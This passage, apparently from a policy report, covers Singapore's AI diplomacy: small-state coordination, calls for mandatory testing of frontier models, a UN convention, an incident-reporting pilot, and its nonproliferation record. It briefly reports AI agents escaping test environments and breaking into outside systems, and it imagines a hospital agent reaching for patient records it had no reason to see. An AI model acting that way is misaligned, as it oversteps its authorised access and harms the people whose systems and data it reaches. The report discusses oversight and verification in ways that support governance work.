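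Singapore does criticise great powers. In 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of the UN Charter and imposed sanctions. That shows it can take a position even when doing so may hurt its own interests. But this was a foreign policy decision, and Russia had never agreed to let Singapore assess its conduct. The invasion was also open, and a secret training run would leave much less public evidence.

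Singapore has also prepared to host the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which normally sits in Hamburg. ITLOS's *Model Agreement* sets out terms for hearing a case in Singapore. Singapore would supply the courtroom, and the tribunal's own judges would decide the case.

The closest precedent is the World Trade Organization panel that ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003. One of its three members was Margaret Liang, a former Singaporean trade diplomat, and the other two came from Iceland and India. Liang served as an individual rather than as a representative of Singapore, under rules that the United States had accepted in advance. An appeals body upheld the panel's main findings, and the United States lifted the tariffs that December, under threat of European retaliation. An AI treaty could use Singaporean experts in the same way, and Washington and Beijing would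 then have to trust a panel of mixed nationality rather than the Singapore government.

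## What does Singapore seek from other small states and the United Nations?

Singapore wants small states to help write international rules on AI, partly through the United Nations. Until recently, it mainly offered them a forum and practical advice. But in September 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined a call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI safeguards.

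### The Forum of Small States

In 1992, Chew Tai Soo, then Singapore's ambassador to the UN, founded the Forum of Small States in New York with 16 countries. The forum is meant for countries with fewer than 10 million people, and Singapore still convenes it. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) puts its membership at about 108, more than half of the UN's members.

The forum is informal. It has no founding treaty and does not negotiate common positions, so a rich Gulf monarchy and a poor Pacific island can both belong without agreeing on much. Ambassadors meet to share information and to hear from UN officials and candidates for UN posts. This helps delegations of three or four diplomats, who cannot follow every committee themselves. Members also like to see one another in senior posts. Balakrishnan (2023), in *National Statement by Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, welcomed the election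 of Dennis Francis as president of the General Assembly and noted that his country, Trinidad and Tobago, belonged to the forum.

The forum lets Singapore explain an idea to more than half the UN's members and find out early who dislikes it. Its 108 members don't vote as a bloc, and Singapore has no means of making them. If they did, they would have a simple majority in the 193-member General Assembly, though not the two-thirds majority that important questions require.

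In October 2026, at Singapore's annual cybersecurity conference, Balakrishnan explained why this matters for AI. He said that a few powerful states and big technology companies must not monopolise the rules (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies and governed territory, although he said he hoped the two were not the same. The comparison has some local relevance, because the British company founded Singapore as a free port.

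Singapore's influence at the UN also comes from people in senior posts. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* reports that, besides the diplomats who have chaired negotiations there, Balakrishnan has cited Daren Tang, who runs the World Intellectual Property Organization and oversaw the conclusion of two new treaties.

### The AI Playbook for Small States

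In 2022 Singapore added a digital branch to the forum. The branch's best-known product is the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Josephine Teo launched in New York in September 2024, at the time of the UN's Summit of the Future. IMDA wrote it with Rwanda's ministry for information technology, drawing on the experience of other forum members. It covers how to encourage AI development, train people, govern AI safely and deal with its effects on society.

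The constraints it describes are shortages of money, computing power, data and skilled staff, which make one another worse. A country of 300,000 people may have a single team for data protection, cybersecurity and AI, which has to judge products from companies with more employees than the country has civil servants. The products may also work badly there because few developers will collect data in a language that so few people speak, and the team may be unable to find out.

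Rwanda's involvement made the advice more credible. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the forum, and advice on running a testing laboratory is of little use to a government that cannot pay for one. Rwanda is much poorer, though its population of about 14 million is above the forum's usual limit.

The playbook is voluntary, and no one has to report whether they follow it, so its effect is hard to trace. Southeast Asian governments adopted much of Singapore's 2020 framework as their regional guide, but no government seems to have based its rules on the playbook in a comparable way.

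### From guardrails to mandatory testing

Singapore's message at the UN was still quite cautious in 2025. That September, Balakrishnan (2025) told the Security Council in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* that guardrails were vital, especially for military AI. He warned that an AI incident could cause a misunderstanding that escalated into war. He suggested that the Council be used to build confidence and share good practice, but did not propose a treaty. *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (Teo, 2026), from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, begins with what countries need in order to adopt AI, such as reliable infrastructure and good data.

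Disclosures then emerged that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a one-page statement that Wong signed. His reason, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), was that AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

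In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders made three requests, each to a different group.

| Addressed to | What the leaders ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with sufficient access | Who makes the tests mandatory; who is qualified; how much access is sufficient |
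| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards; shared reporting of serious incidents; access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Which incidents are serious; who pays |
| UN member states | Explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Which promises to verify; what the thresholds are |

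*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described this as a call for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. That is a fair reading of the leaders' aims, but they did not use the word "binding", and they used "mandatory" only in their request to companies. A test becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law or makes it a condition of doing business, and none of the signatories promised to do either.

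"Enable verification" is just as vague. It could mean that an institution agrees on test methods and approves laboratories, or that it sends inspectors into data centres. Governments that support the first may well refuse inspections.

### Who signed, and who didn't

At launch the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Ten of the countries, including Estonia, Iceland, Bahrain and Moldova, have fewer than 10 million people. Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye also joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

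Singapore was the only signatory from Southeast Asia, and no country from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands signed. Rwanda did not sign either. The small states that signed make up about a tenth of the forum's membership. Two more countries had joined by late October, but Singapore's position on frontier AI is not yet that of small states in general.

Many developing countries worry more about being left out than about loss of control. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from that week. Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have the opportunity to shape the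 rules, because AI will affect them all.

The worry about gatekeeping is reasonable. If models must pass a test and only a few rich countries can test frontier models, those countries control everyone's access. The leaders tried to address this by asking for trusted evaluation in all regions and warning against a wider gap in access to AI's benefits. Evaluation is also the part of the Call where Singapore could contribute most, since few other institutes test models in Malay or Khmer. Wong said signatories should "bring more countries along", and an offer of practical help would probably persuade more governments than another warning.

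### What did Balakrishnan propose?

According to Garekar, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider every option, and named a UN framework convention on AI safeguards as one of them. In his view, they "may also need an international institution" to do for AI some of what bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in setting common technical standards.

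Some headlines were stronger than his careful wording. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) describes a talk he gave at the Asia Society in New York, where he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He pointed to the climate and law of the sea treaties, which were hard to negotiate but which states needed. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had been blunter on 22 September, urging countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI.

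Balakrishnan told the Assembly it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted instead rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He compared shared rules to traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

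Balakrishnan's two examples, the ITU and the IAEA, do very different jobs. The ITU coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets technical standards so that one country's equipment works with another's. It does not send inspectors to check whether governments comply. The IAEA also writes standards, for nuclear safety, but it is better known for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since Balakrishnan spoke of technical standards, his remark fits the ITU better. An AI body like the ITU could settle how to measure a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, but determining whether a government had hidden a model with that ability would require a body more like the IAEA.

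According to Koh, Wong called in October for a global independent body to govern AI, so he seems to want more than a standards body. But Singapore has not said publicly what powers that body should have.

### How does a framework convention work?

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on goals, principles and a place to keep negotiating, and leave most of the hard duties to later agreements, often called protocols. A state can usually join the convention without joining every protocol.

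The UN's climate convention is the best-known example. States adopted it in 1992, and it took effect in 1994. It committed them to report their emissions and meet regularly, but set no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding limits for rich countries but took effect only in 2005. The United States joined the convention but never ratified Kyoto. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered American withdrawal from the convention, in the same memorandum that covered Singapore's piracy centre.

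The ozone treaties went much better. States adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later, and the protocol phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join.

AI shares some of these advantages. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they depend on a small number of chipmakers. But there is no harmless substitute for a highly capable model, and the governments of the leading developers want their companies to stay ahead. Restricting trade with non-members is also hard to imagine if the non-members are the United States and China.

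If states agreed on an AI convention, the first text might require each of them to name an authority for AI safety, report serious incidents and attend a yearly meeting. Scientists could advise that meeting on which tests were reliable. A later protocol might require outside testing of any model above a certain capability, once governments agreed on how to measure it. Because AI tests are still immature, leaving them to a later protocol would let negotiators set up the institution without writing a weak test into the treaty.

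A convention seems useful, provided nobody treats it as a substitute for faster agreements among smaller groups. A crisis may suddenly make governments willing to accept strict rules, and it would help to have a secretariat, a scientific body and some agreed definitions by then. But a convention may take too long to produce limits. The Kyoto limits came five years after the climate convention, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A convention could also give governments an excuse to hold meetings while developers carry on as before.

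The Council of Europe already opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but that treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states exclude activities that protect national security. Those activities may include some of the most dangerous uses of frontier models.

Great-power support for multilateral AI governance is uncertain at best. At the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. US President Donald Trump told the same meeting that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

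### Tan Kiat How's shorter list

Two days before Balakrishnan's speech, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at MDDI, gave a more practical account of what countries could agree on. He spoke in Singapore at a forum organised by Business China, which promotes ties between Singapore and China. Lee reported him saying that the aim was not to make every country regulate AI the same way.

Tan wanted credible ways to evaluate models, and more consistency in what the evaluations measure, particularly for cyber operations, biological research and autonomous action. He wanted countries to agree on when a result should trigger extra safeguards, such as restricting access to a dangerous capability, limiting the tools a model can reach, keeping logs, and making sure an operator can step in. He also asked for incident reporting, and for communication channels that stay open "even when competition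 is intense".

Governments could do all of this without a treaty, but Tan's trigger for safeguards would be hard to agree on. A threshold is useful only if different laboratories get similar results, and Singapore and South Korea got different results when they tested the same agent. If a threshold fell between their two scores, only one of the two governments would demand safeguards.

His list is also narrower than Singapore's existing work, because it leaves out fairness, explainability and most of the other principles in AI Verify. It is more ambitious in putting first the dangerous capabilities on which Singapore has published no assessment of its own.

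### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Wong took up the last item on Tan's list on 28 October, at an online meeting that Finland and Norway held for leaders of the 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Interested countries agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share.
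2. They work out how to collect and exchange that information securely.
3. They run the pilot, find out what works and where the practical difficulties are, and build confidence.
4. Only then do they consider a wider framework.

Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. He wanted information about failures to include near misses, where harm could easily have happened but didn't. The law often doesn't require anyone to report these.

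A hospital's AI agent, for example, might try to open the records of patients it has no reason to see and be blocked by the software. Without the pilot, the hospital would fix the settings and do nothing more. Under the pilot, it could also report the attempt to a national authority, which would record it in an agreed category and tell the other countries which model was involved and what the agent had been asked to do. If hospitals in Norway and Kenya had seen the same thing, the three governments would have good reason to suspect the model rather than one hospital's settings.

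Two weeks earlier, Singapore and other countries had asked AI companies for full and immediate transparency, according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026). Governments could compare a company's account with reports from users to see if the company had left something out.

Wong modelled the idea on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because some reporting schemes protect them from punishment. The AI reporting trial would need a similar rule, because a bank might otherwise decide that reporting a near miss would only bring questions from its regulator and a complaint from its supplier. The countries would also have to decide how long to keep a report secret, since a description of how an agent got past a safeguard could help an attacker exploit the same weakness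 before anyone fixed it.

Singapore has useful experience here because it hosts the centre that collects piracy reports from governments across Asia. Wong suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead particular pieces of work and build on what already exists. But the proposal as reported had no host, budget or starting date, and by early December there was no sign that the pilot had started.

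### Did Singapore join the Paris Declaration?

Singapore did not join the governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. The declaration stayed open to endorsements, but Singapore does not seem to have signed by early December.

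Much of the text matches what Singapore says it wants. The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share information about serious incidents. They also gave a role to the international network of AI institutes, whose testing work Singapore has helped to lead. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch version adds verification to the Canadian version's list of areas that urgently need results.

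Singapore has given no public reason for staying out. One possible reason is the promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, which would fit awkwardly with a system of voluntary frameworks. But only 5 of the 20 countries that had launched the Call signed in Paris, and Germany, Australia and Spain did not sign either. The simplest explanation may be that most governments had not cleared the text in time.

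Singapore did sign the San Francisco Declaration that month, alongside the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the UAE and Britain, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The declaration aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, and China may see signing it as taking a side. Since Singapore was willing to sign an AI declaration in November 2026, a general reluctance to sign things cannot explain its absence from Paris.

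### Is this a break with soft law?

Singapore's aim is new, but its method is mostly unchanged. No Singaporean foreign minister had previously raised a UN treaty on AI safeguards in the Security Council or, it seems, anywhere else. In every project it has designed itself, Singapore starts with volunteers, tests what works and leaves the question of binding rules for later, as IMDA did when it developed AI Verify.

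A useful test is to ask what Singapore would have to change at home.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the burden | Would Singapore need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing of frontier models | Foreign developers | Probably, but no local company would face the main duty |
| Agreed thresholds for safeguards | Foreign developers, and companies that deploy their models | Not unless the thresholds were binding |
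| Incident-reporting pilot | Governments and companies that volunteer | No |
| Framework convention | Every state that joined | Probably, if only to give an authority the power to collect information |

By this measure, Singapore has given up very little. Critics could fairly call it convenient that Singapore supports mandatory tests for companies based elsewhere while its own banks and hospitals still choose which risks to test for.

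A state can sensibly prefer voluntary guidance at home and still want binding rules abroad. Singapore can influence local companies through regulators and government contracts, but only an international rule could reach a model trained in California or Hangzhou.

That argument would be stronger if Singapore accepted some binding duty itself, and the best candidate is reporting serious AI incidents. A short law could require banks, hospitals and public agencies to report them, and the government could then ask others in the pilot to do the same. This would be much less burdensome than a general AI law, and Singapore could hardly expect foreign developers to disclose incidents if its own companies didn't have to.

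### Has Singapore offered to do the testing?

Singapore does not seem to have publicly offered to test frontier models for other countries or for a future UN body. Balakrishnan, Tan and Wong all said that good testing matters, but none of them said that Singapore should be the one to do it.

Tan hinted at what Singapore wants instead. He compared AI to finance, where Singapore became an international centre despite its small market because companies and investors from many countries could operate there with confidence. He hoped Singapore would become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value. A country with that ambition benefits from reliable international tests, no matter who runs them.

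An offer would also be premature. Koh reported that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional head of policy, said Singapore does not get priority access to the company's unreleased models, even though the two had just agreed to hold exchanges on evaluation.

Singapore also has a financial interest in one of the companies it would have to judge. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC and the Singapore AISI are separate organisations, and there is no sign that the investment has influenced any test. But a rival developer or the Chinese government could reasonably ask how a state that profits from Anthropic's success would handle a bad result for an Anthropic model. Singapore could address this concern by publishing rules that keep GIC out of the institute's work and by letting laboratories in other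 countries repeat the institute's tests.

Singapore will have several chances in 2027 to make a more definite proposal. It chairs ASEAN that year, the UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May, and Switzerland hosts an AI summit in Geneva in June.

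## How has Singapore kept and enforced nonproliferation agreements?

Singapore has joined the main treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, apart from the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It has no nuclear industry, so its hardest job is policing trade. Its port is one of the world's busiest, and officials have to find weapons-related goods among tens of millions of containers a year without slowing the rest. Singapore has strict laws against trading such goods illegally and has imprisoned people for breaking UN sanctions, but it has little experience of inspecting other countries.

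### Treaty record

Most of the dates in the table come from bodies that keep official records. The United States, one of three depositaries of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), lists the treaty's parties in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The other official dates are in the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* and in *Republic of Singapore*, from the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban. The dates for the test-ban and biological weapons treaties come from two databases, the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and AMPEID's *Singapore*.

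| Agreement | What Singapore accepted | Signed | Ratified or in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Not to acquire nuclear weapons | 5 February 1970 | Ratified 10 March 1976 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not to develop or keep biological weapons | 19 June 1972 | Ratified 2 December 1975 |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Checks on nuclear material | 18 October 1977 | In force the same day |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons; declarations and inspections | 14 January 1993 | Ratified 21 May 1997 |
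| Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone | No nuclear weapons of its own or on its soil | 15 December 1995 | Ratified 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions | 14 January 1999 | Ratified 10 November 2001; treaty not yet in force |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | More information and wider access for inspectors | 22 September 2005 | In force 31 March 2008 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | – | Not signed | – |

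Singapore's nuclear duties are light in practice. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore*, the country has no nuclear facilities, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It also has a small quantities protocol, which exempts states with very little nuclear material from most routine inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more demanding because Singapore has a large petrochemical industry, whose companies may have to declare what they make and admit inspectors.

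Singapore also supports the IAEA, the inspectors' organisation. Lim (2025) told the UN in *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary at the General Debate* that Singapore renewed an agreement with the agency in July 2025 to train people from other countries in subjects such as radiation safety.

### Why has Singapore stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty?

Singapore voted to start the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban and took part in them. But it was the only country to abstain on the final text in July 2017, which 122 countries supported and the Netherlands opposed (Tabirian 2017, *Global Nuke Ban Adopted at U.N*). Singapore is now the only ASEAN member that has not signed.

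Khoo (2017) gave the government's reason that October in *Statement by Mr John Khoo, First Secretary, Permanent Mission of Singapore*. He regretted that the negotiators had not fully addressed Singapore's concerns, and said the ban should not affect states' rights and obligations under the NPT, the test-ban treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones or the law of the sea. Singapore repeated this position in November 2025 but has not specified which rights it thinks are at risk. The reference to the law of the sea suggests that it worries about the passage of foreign warships, some of which may carry nuclear weapons, through the straits its port depends on.

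The Ban Monitor argues that Singapore already complies with every prohibition in the nuclear ban treaty and could join without changing its conduct. Khoo replied, in effect, that disarmament makes meaningful progress only when all the relevant parties take part, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

### How does Singapore control weapons-related trade?

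Singapore's main nonproliferation law, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), took effect on 1 January 2003. It covers goods and technology that could help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction, and the missiles that deliver them. It also covers conventional military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Activity | Example |
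|---|---|
| Export | A local company sends a listed machine tool to a customer abroad |
| Transhipment | Port workers move a container from one ship to another |
| Transit | A ship calls at Singapore and leaves with the goods still on board |
| Intangible transfer | An engineer emails a controlled design abroad |
| Brokering | A trader in Singapore arranges a sale between two other countries |

Suppose a trader wants to ship vacuum pumps to a factory overseas. If the pumps meet the specifications on the control list, the trader needs a permit and must apply at least five working days before loading. If they fall just short, the trader can normally ship them without a permit. But the act also has a "catch-all" rule. According to Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control*, it covers any goods intended or likely to be used for weapons of mass destruction. Even an unlisted pump therefore needs a permit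 if the factory makes parts for a secret uranium enrichment plant.

The government has tried to protect trade while enforcing these rules. It keeps separate, shorter lists for goods in transhipment and transit, so most cargo that only changes ships avoids the full licensing process. It has expanded these lists over time, adding 37 product categories to each in May 2019, according to Singapore Customs' *Singapore’s Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020). Companies with good internal controls can get bulk permits instead of applying for each shipment.

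Singapore Customs issues the permits and works with the border agency and the police to investigate offences. It also shares intelligence with foreign governments. Like IMDA, it has two jobs that can conflict: making trade easy and keeping it secure. Its slogan, "We Make Trade Easy, Fair & Secure", lists both.

The rule on electronic transfers could be useful for AI because it already covers controlled technology that someone in Singapore puts on a computer for people abroad to open. If states agreed to restrict the transfer of certain models, Singapore could add their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to its control list.

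### Penalties and cases

A first offence under the act carries up to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. For repeat offenders, the maximum rises to three years and S$200,000 or four times the value. Linking the fine to the value of the goods makes it a better deterrent for expensive technology than the fixed fines in Singapore's online laws.

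The best-known cases relied on other laws. In July 2013 Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean ship carrying Cuban missile parts and two fighter jets under sacks of sugar. Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company, had paid about US$72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. In 2016 a court fined the company S$180,000, partly for breaking UN sanctions and partly for running an unlicensed money-transfer business.

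The High Court overturned the sanctions conviction a year later. Singapore's regulations covered money that could reasonably contribute to nuclear, missile or similar weapons programmes, and the judge found that prosecutors had not proved that a canal fee met this test. The conviction for unlicensed transfers stood. The result shows that Singapore's courts will rule against the government in a politically sensitive case, but also that a sanctions law worded too narrowly can fail to cover an obvious target.

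Prosecutors did better against Ng Kheng Wah, whose company, T Specialist, sold about S$6 million of luxury goods to North Korea despite a UN ban. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 34 months in prison for the sales and for defrauding banks, and fined the company S$880,000. Singapore had already stopped all trade with North Korea in November 2017, as international pressure on Pyongyang grew.

A third case shows how Singapore treats other countries' rules. American prosecutors accused a group of Singaporeans of helping to send US-made radio parts to Iran, some of which later turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2012 the High Court refused to extradite two of them over the Iran shipments because the American charge did not match an extraditable offence in Singapore. Indonesia later arrested one of the two, Lim Yong Nam, and extradited him to the United States, where he received a 40-month sentence.

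Singapore has taken the same approach to servers with advanced AI chips. It "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), so prosecutors have charged the suspects with fraud and money laundering instead. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Some servers went on to Malaysia, and investigators suspect that they contained chips the United States does not allow China to buy. The police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million. On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged another person with 41 offences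 over 917 servers, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). There was no sign of a verdict by early December.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. Six months earlier, the Spanish navy had boarded a ship carrying hidden North Korean missiles to Yemen, but US officials let the cargo go because they had no legal grounds to seize it. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Governments that endorse its statement of principles promise to share intelligence, search suspect ships in their own waters or under their own flag, and consider letting others board their ships. More than 90 countries had endorsed it by 2009, according to Singapore's defence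 ministry (MINDEF 2009).

The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Singapore's Participation in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2019) reports that Singapore has belonged to the initiative's group of operational experts since 2003. Singapore has also hosted at least four PSI exercises, all called Deep Sabre.

| Year | Participants | What they practised |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 2,000 people from 13 countries | Stopping a merchant ship with an illegal cargo |
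| 2009 | 13 countries | Tracking a suspect ship through Singapore waters and searching it in port |
| 2016 | More than 800 people from 21 countries | Coordinating agencies and governments |
| 2021 | 130 people from 23 countries, some of them online | Coordinating agencies and governments |

Singapore's first Proliferation Security Initiative exercise was also the first in Southeast Asia, according to MINDEF's *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2005). In the 2009 exercise, navies and patrol aircraft searched for a merchant vessel that was supposed to be carrying weapons of mass destruction. Quek's *Multinational, Inter-Agency Cooperation at PSI Exercise* (2009) describes how officers at a command centre in Changi pooled intelligence and planned the response. In a separate demonstration, the navy would send a suspect ship back to port, where customs officers, police,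 border officials and civil defence staff would search it. The 2016 exercise included countries that had not endorsed the initiative, so Singapore could show them how it worked without asking them to join.

China has not joined. It says it shares the goal, but fears that the participants may stop ships in ways that international law doesn't allow. On the high seas, only the country whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it. The law of the sea lets a foreign warship board without that country's consent in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, but not for carrying weapons materials.

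Supporters reply that the principles require participants to follow international law, which usually means acting in their own waters or getting the flag state's permission. That answers the objection in principle, but China is also concerned about who decides which ships are suspect, since the United States set up the initiative outside the UN. In 2009 Beijing voted for a Security Council resolution that called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo, with the flag state's consent if the ship was on the high seas. China can therefore accept inspections when it has had a say in the rules, which matters for the design of an AI treaty.

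### Does this record qualify Singapore to inspect others?

Singapore has usually followed international rules, often when powerful countries were pressing for them. Its strategic-goods law came into force after the attacks of September 2001, while Singapore was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. The AI server prosecutions began in February 2025, weeks after American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter about chip shipments to China. The Ministry of Home Affairs says no foreign government requested the investigation, which followed an anonymous tip.

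Besides outside pressure, Singapore has its own reasons to enforce these agreements. Teo Chee Hean, then defence minister, said in 2005 that the country's "size and vulnerability" made stopping the spread of these weapons a core security priority, according to Pioneer, the armed forces' magazine. A port that smugglers use also risks losing its customers' trust and its access to advanced technology. These are good reasons to expect Singapore to honour an AI treaty it joined.

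Inspecting other countries is different from enforcing agreements at home. Singapore can search a ship in its own port because its law applies there and the captain cannot easily refuse. An AI inspector might need to enter a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, demand records from an unwilling company, and then accuse that company's government of cheating.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, shows how quickly a national authority can come to depend on foreign help. The police could not establish from declarations made in Singapore whether servers sent to Malaysia had gone on to another country, so they asked for records abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 had brought little help. It also says that Singapore learned of US interest in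 Megaspeed only in June 2025, when US officials checked the company's premises. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that the US investigation began in 2024 and that Singaporean officers took part in the check.

By mid-November the two governments had agreed to discuss the case, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). If two friendly governments have this much trouble sharing evidence about one company, an AI treaty would need to give its inspectors a right to obtain companies' records.

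Singapore has some experience of judging other states' compliance as part of a group. It has served six terms on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which decides whether countries have broken their safeguards agreements. In September 2005 it was one of 22 members that voted to find Iran in non-compliance, based on evidence the agency's inspectors had gathered. Singapore's own technical role in international verification is limited mainly to a laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

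Singapore's customs work may be more useful to an international AI regime than its treaty record. Officers who check end users, compare shipping documents and follow goods through several companies already have many of the skills needed to trace AI chips. Singapore could offer that experience to an international body without having to judge whether the United States or China had broken a commitment.

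## How does testing a product differ from verifying a treaty?

Product testers and treaty inspectors may ask the same model the same questions. But a company that hires a tester usually wants to find the faults in its product, while a state that is breaking a treaty wants inspectors to miss the violation.

Verifying a treaty is harder than testing a product because the party that supplies the evidence may be trying to cheat. Some people use "verification" for both activities. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses the term for independently confirming how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were sound. A bank might want to know the same things about a model it was buying.

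### Who wants the fault found?

| | Testing a product | Verifying a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the check | The developer, the deployer or a buyer | The other parties, directly or through an international body |
| Who chooses what to check | Usually the client | The inspectors, within the treaty's terms |
| What counts as failure | A result below the client's threshold | A broken rule, and perhaps a refusal to cooperate |
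| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the treaty guarantees |
| Confidentiality | Covers trade secrets and customer data | Also covers military secrets |
| Motive to conceal | Usually weak before launch, stronger if results will be public | Strong if the state is cheating |
| Consequences | Repairs, a delayed launch or a lost sale | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the end of the agreement |

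The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the testers' clients as companies that want to find weaknesses before deployment. A bank, for example, would much rather its tester found a data leak than a newspaper reported one.

A company that wants to find faults in its product may still not want to publish them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. Some product tests also serve a regulator, which gives the manufacturer a reason to cheat. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Product testers therefore need some of a treaty inspector's suspicion whenever a company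 would benefit more from a pass than from an accurate result.

A refusal to cooperate is also harder to handle under a treaty. If a client withholds documents, a product tester can say so in the report or drop the job. If treaty inspectors did the same, a cheating state would escape inspection. Treaties can address this by making non-cooperation itself a violation.

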